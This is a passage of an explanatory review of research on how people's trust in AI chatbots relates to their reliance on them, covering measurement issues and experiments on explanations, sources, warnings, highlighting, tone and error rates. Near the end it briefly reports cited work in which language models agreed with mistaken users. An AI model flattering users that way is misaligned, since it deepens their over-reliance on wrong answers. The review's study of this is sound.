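These figures are much higher than those from the other studies mainly because of how the researchers calculated them. They worked out how often people switched at each trust rating, then correlated the ratings with those shares. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch in 25% of disagreements when their trust rating is 0, in 30% when it is 1, and so on up to 75% when it is 10. The 11 shares lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if all the ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.32, since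 even people with a trust rating of 10 don't switch a quarter of the time.

Average switching rose with trust. People gave each trust rating before they saw the next question, so their decision on that question cannot have influenced the rating. But trust may not have caused the switching. Someone who keeps getting science questions wrong has good reason both to trust the AI and to switch to its answers. The researchers also pooled decisions from different people, so high ratings may have come mostly from people who switched often throughout. Comparing each person's decisions when their trust was higher and lower than usual would show whether the same person switches more when they trust the AI more.

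The doctors accepted more of the AI's diagnoses, both correct and wrong, when they trusted it more. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from behaviour, as the company in the opening example did. Their study is the most direct test of whether reliance reveals trust. They tested several methods of estimating a person's trust from records of the interaction alone, including machine learning. None could accurately identify when trust was low or high, even with repeated decisions from the same people.

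### Competence, closeness and experience

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that human experts had recommended to address flood-barrier risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. In each version of the experiment, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it, which the researchers counted as following the assistant.

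The study measured trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust, and only competence trust predicted the final decision. Controlling for the first decision and several personal characteristics, its standardised coefficient was 0.21, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

Emotional trust may still affect reliance. The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, so the analysis had to estimate the effect of each from the few people who were high on one and low on the other. Participants also rated their trust after making their decision, as in the TAIGHA experiment. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot conclude that trust caused the reliance.

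Their results on personal characteristics are stronger evidence that reliance does not simply reflect trust, because some characteristics were related to the two in opposite directions. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow the assistant. More agreeable people had more trust but were less likely to follow it.

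The researchers suggest that people who know more about AI may have followed the assistant strategically, without thinking it very competent, or may have overrated their ability to judge its arguments. They did not test either idea. Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI, so this measure may partly reflect confidence.

People who used chatbots more often trusted the assistant more, as the second explanation would predict, but frequency of use had no clear separate link with whether they followed the assistant. Greater trust in chatbots may also lead people to use them more often. A study that followed new users for several months could show whether trust or frequent use came first.

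### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Low correlations do not necessarily mean that trust and reliance have little to do with each other. Both measures contain random error, and this makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Here, reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, is one estimate of it. A trust questionnaire may have a reliability of 0.95, but a single decision to accept or reject advice is a poor measure of a person's general tendency to rely on AI. Suppose the reliability of that single decision is 0.30 and the true correlation between trust and the tendency to rely on AI is 0.70. The observed correlation would then be 0.70 × √(0.95 × 0.30),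 or about 0.37, close to the TAIGHA result.

A researcher can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. TAIGHA's trust items had an alpha of 0.94, but nobody can calculate the reliability of the reliance measure from one decision per person. The estimate depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumed reliability of one decision | True correlation if the observed one is 0.35 |
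|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 |

Observing more decisions per person would reduce the uncertainty. The reliability of an average over several decisions follows the formula for alpha, with decisions in place of questionnaire items. If a single decision has a reliability of 0.30, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.77, and a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as about 0.60. Participants in the fact-checking experiment made eight decisions each, and even the doubtful correlation of 0.425 is well below 0.60. The true correlation for that task was probably lower than 0.70, unless participants' decisions were much less consistent than assumed here.

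A yes-or-no outcome lowers the correlation further. Suppose trust scores follow a bell curve, everyone with above-average trust switches to the AI's answer, and nobody else does. Trust then predicts every decision, but *r* is only about 0.80, because the scores vary within each group while the decisions do not.

The correction for error, however, assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people adjust their trust ratings to fit what they have just done, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction raises it further. The formula may also treat sensible variation in reliance as error. For example, a person who follows a chatbot's advice about a rash but not about chest pain may be responding to the difference in risk.

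Whether to correct the correlation for measurement error also depends on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to know whether trusting people are generally more reliant has a reason to correct it. A hospital that wants to predict whether a patient will follow the next piece of advice should use the uncorrected correlation, because that decision will be just as unpredictable as the ones in the study.

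### Why trust and reliance separate

Students who distrust AI sometimes turn to it more often than to people they trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for about an hour each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering by people and by AI, some with the labels swapped, and talked about where they go for help. They trusted teaching assistants more than AI, because teaching assistants know the subject and have seen where students struggle. But the students avoided asking teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI heavily despite doubting its accuracy, because it was always available and nobody would judge them.

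One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another used AI "way more than I probably should", but valued being able to check its answers in private. If the second student did check them, that student relied on AI less than the quote suggests.

Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Their eight interviews can show that people sometimes rely on a source they distrust, but not how often this happens, and the researchers did not observe how the students worked outside the interview. Comparing sources also doesn't show whether students who trust AI more rely on it more. For example, three students might rate their trust in AI at 2, 3 and 4 out of 7 and ask it 10, 20 and 30 questions a month, respectively, while all three rate teaching assistants at 6 and ask them one question a month. Each student would rely more on AI despite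 trusting it less than teaching assistants, but across the three students, reliance on AI would still rise with trust in it.

When people have no alternative, reliance can stop varying with trust. If every student stuck at 2 a.m. asks a chatbot and uses its answer, those who trust it will behave the same as those who don't. Patton cites a review in which Hoff and Bashir argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them.

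The time and effort needed to check an answer can also make reliance differ from trust. Someone with plenty of time can verify an answer they doubt, but someone in a hurry may have to accept it or go without one. Patton expected people with a heavy workload to depend on automation whatever they thought of it, but three experiments that varied workload gave mixed results. In one, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though they also trusted the automation less. They may have had no attention to spare for monitoring it.

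Checking was unusually easy in the fact-checking experiment, where the evidence was one click away and participants had up to five minutes per claim. Sixty-four percent of them opened both documents for every claim. When checking is this easy, people who distrust an AI can act on that distrust. The link between trust and reliance may be weaker when people have to search several websites or wait for an appointment to check the AI's output.

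Two people who trust a chatbot equally may rely on it to different degrees if one is more self-confident, because people compare the AI with themselves. In Patton's first experiment, people managed a simulated warehouse and could use automation if they chose. Those who had more trust and less self-confidence used it more. The difference between trust and self-confidence was also related to use in two further experiments, in which people had to detect hostile ships.

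This comparison limits how closely trust alone can predict reliance. Suppose a person's reliance depends only on trust minus self-confidence, that both vary equally across people, and that they correlate at ρ with each other. The correlation between trust and reliance is then

*r* = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

If trust and self-confidence are unrelated, the correlation between trust and reliance (*r*) is 0.71. If trust and self-confidence correlate at 0.5, because some people are optimistic about everything, *r* is 0.5. If they correlate at 0.8, *r* is only 0.32, although trust influences everyone's reliance just as strongly. Researchers who measure trust without self-confidence may therefore underestimate how much trust affects reliance.

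### Whether reliance follows perceived legitimacy

A student may trust a chatbot to write a good essay but refuse to use it because she thinks that would be cheating. Perceived legitimacy explains why her reliance does not follow her trust. Another student may think it is cheating and do it anyway. The company would be wrong to infer from the second student's use that the student considers it legitimate, just as it can be wrong to infer trust when someone uses the chatbot because they have nobody else to ask.

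How often either case occurs is unclear. As of late 2026, no study appears to have measured perceived legitimacy, trust and reliance together for a language model's answers. The legitimacy experiments described earlier mostly asked people to rate companies, governments, managers or news organisations that used AI. Li and Lu came closest by measuring legitimacy, trust and acceptance, but acceptance of AI in journalism is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Researchers who observe reliance rarely ask participants whether they consider the AI a proper source.

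In the flood-budget experiment, more than half of the participants who had approved the experts' budget changed their minds after talking to an assistant. Yazan and colleagues did not measure perceived legitimacy, so their results do not show whether these participants regarded an AI as a proper adviser on public spending. They may have found its arguments convincing while still thinking that a city should never take such advice from a chatbot.

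Tyler's account gives a theoretical reason to expect some link between perceived legitimacy and reliance, at least where an AI system's decisions bind people. When a chatbot only gives advice, perceived legitimacy may affect whether people consult it more than whether they accept its answer. A patient who thinks only doctors should give medical advice will probably not ask a chatbot. If she does ask, and the answer seems right, her objection may have less effect on whether she accepts it.

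Reliance could also lead to perceived legitimacy. People may take a chatbot for granted, and so regard it as legitimate in Suchman's cognitive sense, because they and everyone they know already use it. High reliance would then not show that they saw the chatbot as legitimate before they started using it.

The usual laboratory design is badly suited to detecting a link between perceived legitimacy and reliance. In a judge-advisor experiment, the researcher supplies the AI and invites people to consider its advice, which makes using it seem acceptable to almost everyone. When people differ less in perceived legitimacy, its correlation with reliance is weaker. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in everyday life. If the experiment halves the standard deviation of legitimacy judgements and changes nothing else, the correlation falls to about 0.28. People who strongly object to AI advice may also decline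 to take part, which would narrow the range of judgements further.

A better experiment would let people choose between a chatbot and another source, such as a pharmacist who takes longer to reply. Researchers could reuse the two facts suggested earlier for testing legitimacy items, telling a random half of the participants about the training on patients' records and an independently chosen random half about the chatbot's errors. They would record which source each person consulted and whether they followed its advice. Some participants would rate legitimacy and trust before choosing and others afterward, to see whether the order affects the ratings. If the news about patients' records lowered legitimacy ratings but people used the chatbot as much as before, high reliance would be poor evidence that people thought the chatbot legitimate. If people avoided the chatbot but still expected its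 answers to be right, perceived legitimacy would probably be affecting reliance without changing trust.

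## How features of a chatbot's answers change trust and reliance

Researchers can measure the effect of a feature, such as a list of sources, by giving people chatbot answers with and without it and comparing how often they accept the answers. Comparing people who trust a chatbot with people who don't cannot show this effect. The results of such experiments matter to the companies that build chatbots, because these companies decide whether answers come with sources, warnings or a friendly greeting.

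A useful feature would make people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If a feature lowers acceptance of both by the same amount, it has made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Chatbots usually follow an answer with supporting details. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details an explanation, whether or not they reflect how the model reached the answer. In their experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, they saw a prepared answer from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

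| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

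Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening one may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and a chatbot that cited nonexistent pages would probably not produce the same benefit.

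Whether explanations or sources lead to more right answers depends on how accurate the chatbot is. With a chatbot that was right half the time, participants got 48% of questions right with explanations alone and 53% with sources alone. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have got 72% right with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Giving both would have been best, with 74% right. Explanations alone and sources alone would have led to equally many right answers with a chatbot that was right about 75% of the time.

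Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation. Contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations without making people much more suspicious than they were with no explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally in the answers to three questions, so something else about those questions may also have made people doubt the answers.

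Participants in Kim and colleagues' study rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7, but did not fill in a trust questionnaire. Adding an explanation raised the rating to 5.5 for both right and wrong answers, from 2.6 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones.

### Tools for checking answers

A second AI system can also provide explanations to help people check the first system's answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 US adults 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals. The questions covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked a language model to produce plausible errors.

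Each participant had one of three aids: the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation written by a language model. Afterwards they used the short form of the TIAS to rate their trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Average trust was 5.4 out of 7 with the AI explanations, 4.3 with the paragraphs and 4.1 with the whole article.

Overall accuracy hardly differed (86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanations). But these averages hide a large difference in how people treated wrong answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from two figures that the researchers reported:

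wrong answers accepted = (overall acceptance − overall accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the AI explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Aid | Trust in the AI | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 4.1 | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Matching paragraphs | 4.3 | 84% | 19% | 33 |
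| AI explanation | 5.4 | 98% | 60% | 25 |

The AI explanations raised both trust and reliance, and most of the extra reliance was on wrong answers. The matching paragraphs saved time, but they reduced acceptance of right and wrong answers by about 7 percentage points each, so they did not make people better at telling the two apart.

The explanations may have done so badly partly because of the study's setup. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. Participants who believed a second system had independently checked an answer had a fairly good reason to accept it. An AI that looked for errors might have helped them more.

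Irons and colleagues suggest that trust may also have risen because people who had accepted most of the AI's answers concluded that it was accurate.

### Chatbot answers and search results

Someone who uses a search engine sees several sources and may notice that they disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how this difference affects decisions. The study asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by finding which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered questions directly.

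For the first four pairs of cars, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the AI tool and 92% with the search engine), but the group using the AI tool took half as long. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the AI tool often got it wrong, confusing the cargo space with the seats up and the cargo space with the seats folded. On this pair, 93% of the search-engine users chose the right car, compared with 47% of the AI tool users.

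Of the 51 people in the AI group, 24 received an accurate response, often because they had worded the question differently or made several queries. The other 27 received a wrong response and, strikingly, all of them chose the wrong car. The 47% therefore does not mean that nearly half of the group noticed the error. Newer models would probably give the wrong response less often.

After the task, both groups rated the results as similarly reliable. The AI users did not know about the error, so they had no reason to give lower ratings. When people cannot notice mistakes, they can therefore give similar ratings to results that differ greatly in accuracy.

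The 2024 experiment *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than …* compared ChatGPT's answers with excerpts that Google shows above its search results. 199 US residents could answer or skip three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz, gaining five cents for each right answer and losing five for each wrong one. The researchers attributed all the text to an "AI-assistant", so participants did not know whether it came from ChatGPT or Google.

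The first recommendation was right for everyone, the second was right for half of the participants, and the third was wrong for everyone. Overall, neither trust, measured with the short TIAS, nor reliance differed significantly between ChatGPT's answers and Google's excerpts. After learning whether the second recommendation was right, participants who had seen a wrong one rated their trust at 4.20 on average, compared with 4.66 for the others. The type of text did not clearly affect this difference.

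This is only weak evidence that people trust the two kinds of text equally, because an experiment with three questions could easily miss a small difference. One reported result must also contain a mistake. The article says trust fell more steeply for ChatGPT's answers between the first two questions, with a *p*-value below 0.001, but a test statistic at least as large as the one it gives (*F* = 1.01) would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

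The two experiments are compatible because Google's excerpts, like ChatGPT's answers, gave people a single direct answer, while the car buyers who used a search engine had a page of links to compare. People may rely heavily on any single answer, whether or not a language model wrote it.

### Uncertainty in words

A chatbot's answer can include a warning that it may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Most participants saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and everyone could look things up elsewhere.

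One group saw answers that expressed no uncertainty. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a warning, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group answered without AI.

People agreed with 81% of the answers when there were no warnings, 75% when some answers had first-person warnings such as "I'm not sure", and 78% when some had impersonal ones. Only the drop for first-person warnings was statistically significant. However, the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that first-person warnings reduce reliance more than impersonal ones.

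Wording had a clearer effect on people's willingness to use the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness averaged 2.91 with first-person warnings, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. Beliefs about the system's ability, honesty and good intentions stayed at about 3.9 in all three groups. Trust and reliance therefore moved together if trust means willingness to depend on the system, as Mayer and colleagues defined it, but not if it means expecting the system to help.

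Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately:

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings on any answer | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answer without a warning | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answer with a warning | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a warning | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a warning | 83% | 52% |
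| No AI (how often their own answer matched the AI's) | 78% | 35% |

First-person warnings seem to have made people more careful about wrong answers that carried no warning, but impersonal warnings had no such effect. This may be because participants who saw first-person warnings were more likely to attribute the uncertainty to limitations of the system (21% compared with 7%), which could affect any of its answers. Those who saw impersonal warnings more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs confirming.

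The researchers placed the warnings at random, so a warning gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. If people became better at rejecting wrong answers, it was probably because the warnings prompted them to check. With first-person warnings, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of answers with a warning and 23% of those without one. Impersonal warnings reduced agreement with right answers by 12 percentage points and with wrong answers by 15. Much of their effect was therefore to make people rely less on the answers, whether right or wrong.

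### Highlighting, disclaimers and hidden answers

Designers can colour the parts of an answer that are more likely to be wrong, instead of putting a warning in words. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 120 people used an AI search tool to compare three pairs of cars. Some participants saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Others saw those measurements in red and the rest in green.

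For the pair of cars the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. On the two easier pairs, highlighting made no clear difference. Highlighting did not significantly change ratings of the tool's reliability either, so people relied less on a wrong answer without thinking much worse of the tool. Red numbers often led them to ask again. Among those who saw highlighting and began by asking for a direct comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question about the difficult pair, compared with 5 of 24 for an easier one.

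The test favoured highlighting because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the difficult pair. Red highlights tended to appear on the errors, and participants who asked a second time were likely to get the right figures.

Highlighting did less well in Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which compared three ways of reducing over-reliance. About 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. In this judge-advisor experiment, the advice came from GPT-4o and was equally likely to be good or bad. A control group saw the plain advice. The others saw one of these versions:

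- The advice with a disclaimer, which reminded people to verify the information.
- The advice with words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability.
- The advice with the final answer left out, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice:

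| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 percentage points, but reliance on right advice also fell, by 14 points. The second drop could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but there is little sign that highlighting helped people tell right advice from wrong.

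Hiding the answer had a similar effect on the jar estimates, where the drop in the use of good advice was statistically significant. When the advice would have improved their estimate, 67% of people moved towards it if the final number was hidden, compared with 91% of those who saw the plain advice. When the advice would not have helped, the figures were 57% and 85%. People used both good and bad advice less, perhaps because they did not want to do the sum.

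The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved people's ability to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. But Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and only this one had a *p*-value below 0.05 (it was 0.04). If none of the versions had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. A disclaimer on every answer also cannot show which answers are wrong, although it may encourage people to think again. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore it.

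Highlighting may have worked for the cars but not for the logic questions because people could check different things in the two tasks. Car buyers saw a doubtful number and could ask about it again. In the logic task, the colours marked words in an argument, and an improbable word is not necessarily false. Participants also could not ask follow-up questions.

Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate the advice instead of giving them a trust questionnaire. People who saw highlighting relied on the advice less than the control group did, and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. People who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often, but their ratings of accuracy were not clearly lower.

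### Tone and context

People may also respond to parts of an answer unrelated to its content, such as a cheerful greeting. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 450 people on how tone and context affect reliance. An earlier version (2024) describes three experiments with 50 people each.

Participants played a trivia game with several AI agents. They saw a question and the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They won points for relying on a right answer and lost points for relying on a wrong one.

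People in this game have no answer to evaluate, which isolates the effect of an agent's wording but exaggerates it. In one experiment, people relied on 95% of replies that expressed certainty and 10% of those that expressed doubt. The warnings in the medical experiment had much smaller effects, probably because those participants could read the answers and look for other evidence. Researchers also cannot use the game to separate reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones.

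In the paper's 2024 version, the direct effect of adding a greeting was to raise reliance by 1.7% on average, and by 2.9% for "I'm happy to help!". According to the 2025 abstract, such greetings make people see a model as more competent and "in turn, rely 30% more" on its answers. In the 2024 data, the 30% is the difference in reliance between participants who differed in how competent they thought the agent was, not the effect of adding a greeting.

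Greetings changed people's opinions more than their behaviour. Ratings of warmth rose by 33% and competence by 8%, but competence was more closely related to reliance. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, when people used AI to choose collaborators, seeing the AI as intellectually capable predicted reliance better than seeing it as socially capable.

A chatbot's earlier replies can change how much people rely on a phrase. Zhou and colleagues had people play with one agent that was usually confident and one that was usually doubtful. Both sometimes used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". People relied on these phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent, presumably because they stood out as relatively confident. Yet people rated the doubtful agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5 against 3.35),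 and fewer wanted to play with it again (40% against 74%).

People also relied on moderately confident replies more often for mathematics questions (59%) than for law questions (50%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may expect computers to be good at calculation. Whether relying more on mathematical answers is a mistake depends on how accurate the model is in each subject.

### Agreement with the user

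A chatbot that shares a user's opinions may seem more appealing than one that disagrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this with 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, and saw replies from three AI advisers:

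- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it by those values.
- One recommended the same option but justified it by a competing value.
- One appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option.

When choosing which adviser to ask, participants most often picked the one that appealed to their values but recommended the option they did not favour. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the others. People may want to hear a case, based on their own values, against the decision they already favour. This suggests that they do not simply prefer an adviser that agrees with them. When participants considered the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both their values and their favoured decision, but they no longer had a consistent favourite.

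The researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire. Someone who values achievement may still want to go to the party, so an adviser that seemed to disagree with them may sometimes have agreed. The experiment also measured which adviser people chose, not how often they followed its advice. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the results cannot show whether agreement leads to over-reliance.

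A flattering chatbot adapts its answer to what the user has just said. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which language models agreed with mistaken users, and other work in which agreement affected how people judged AI advice. The study's own advisers did not react to what participants said, so the study did not test flattery.

The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR count only cases where the user and the chatbot initially disagree, so they miss much of the effect of flattery. If a woman wrongly thinks that two medicines are safe together and the chatbot agrees, her case is excluded from all three measures, even if the agreement makes her more confident and she stops checking.

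An experimenter could test whether flattery increases over-reliance by asking people a question, having a chatbot endorse the first answers of a random half of them, and then letting everyone look up the facts. If people with wrong answers looked up the facts less often when the chatbot had endorsed their answers, flattery would have increased their over-reliance. Asking everyone to rate the chatbot would show whether its agreement had also raised their trust.

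### Trust and reliance compared

Only the medical experiment, the comparison of ChatGPT with Google's excerpts, and the comparison of checking tools used a trust questionnaire. For the other experiments, the second column of this table gives the closest rating available. Blank cells mark effects that the researchers did not measure. The results for disclaimers, highlighted words and hidden answers come from the logic questions.

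| Feature | Trust or closest rating | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Justification rated higher | Up, from 67% to 78% | Up, from 78% to 83% |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Justification rated higher | Up, from 67% to 73% | Down, from 78% to 68% |
| Contradiction in an explanation (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Justification rated lower | | Down, from 83% to 70% |
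| AI explanation instead of whole article (Irons and colleagues) | Trust up | Up, from 91% to 98% | Up, from 26% to 60% |
| Matching paragraphs instead of whole article (Irons and colleagues) | No clear change | Down, from 91% to 84% | Down, from 26% to 19% |
| AI search instead of web search (Spatharioti and colleagues) | No clear change in rated reliability | | All 27 people with a wrong response followed it |
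| ChatGPT answer instead of Google excerpt (*Users do not trust recommendations …*) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| "I'm not sure" (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | Beliefs unchanged, willingness to use down | Little change | Down |
| Impersonal uncertainty (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | No clear change | Little change | Down slightly |
| Highlighted numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | No clear change in rated reliability | No clear change | Down |
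| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Accuracy rated lower | Down, from 66% to 52% | Down, from 56% to 38% |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | No clear change in rated accuracy | Up, from 66% to 71% | Down, from 56% to 44% |
| Hidden answer (Bo and colleagues) | No clear change in rated accuracy | Down, from 66% to 58% | Down, from 56% to 37% |
| Greeting (Zhou and colleagues) | Competence rated higher | | |
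| Shared values with the opposite recommendation (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*) | Chosen more often as an adviser | | |

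## What laboratory findings say about everyday use

A company's users may not react to sources, warnings and highlighting as study participants did, because ordinary use differs from the usual experiment in how often the AI is wrong, how serious the consequences of a mistake are, who uses the system and for how long.

### How often the AI is wrong

The AI was wrong half the time in both of Kim and colleagues' experiments and in Bo and colleagues' logic test. Experimenters use high error rates so that they can observe how participants treat wrong answers. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time and each participant saw eight answers, about two-thirds of participants would never see a wrong one.

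However, frequent errors make the consequences of over-reliance look larger. Someone who accepts 80% of wrong answers will accept 40 wrong answers per 100 questions when the AI is wrong half the time, and 4 when it is wrong 5% of the time. The over-reliance score is 80% in both cases.

A lower error rate can also change which kind of mistake matters more. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 items. In one version of the experiment, participants adopted 77% of its right suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. If they treated a better AI the same way, the results per 100 items would be:

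| Share of items the AI gets wrong | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (as in the experiment) | 38 | 9 |
| 5% | 3 | 22 |

With the AI in the experiment, over-reliance costs more right answers than under-reliance does. With the better AI, the reverse is true.

A feature that helps in the laboratory could therefore do harm elsewhere. In Bo and colleagues' logic test, highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, though the second drop may have been due to chance. In 100 disagreements where half of the advice is wrong, highlighting would prevent 9 acceptances of wrong advice and 7 of right advice. If only 5 of the 100 pieces of advice were wrong, it would prevent about 1 acceptance of wrong advice and 13 of right advice. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did about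 15 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

### Whether people notice rare errors

These calculations assume that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, but they may not. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

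People relied less on the tool when it failed more often, but the difference was small. If they had bid according to the success rate they saw, bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. Some may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their own ability. Research on older diagnostic systems found a similar pattern. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but their dependence falls further short of what its reliability warrants.

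Both findings suggest that under-reliance may be common when an AI is accurate. But participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment saw every failure, whereas chatbot users know only about the errors they notice. They may notice a smaller share when errors are rare.

Some of the evidence for this comes from studies of people searching for other rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. Using the majority verdict of several students usually reduced errors, but when only one image in ten showed a cancerous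 cell, it increased the misses because most students were making the same mistake.

Spotting a cancerous cell differs from spotting an AI error, partly because someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can look it up. Studies of people supervising machines are closer to chatbot use. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable. It cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

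Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a better AI's errors may also be more convincing. *EduPanel* (2026) offers some indirect support. Researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then checked the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. Smaller errors were therefore harder to notice, though this does not show that better models make smaller errors.

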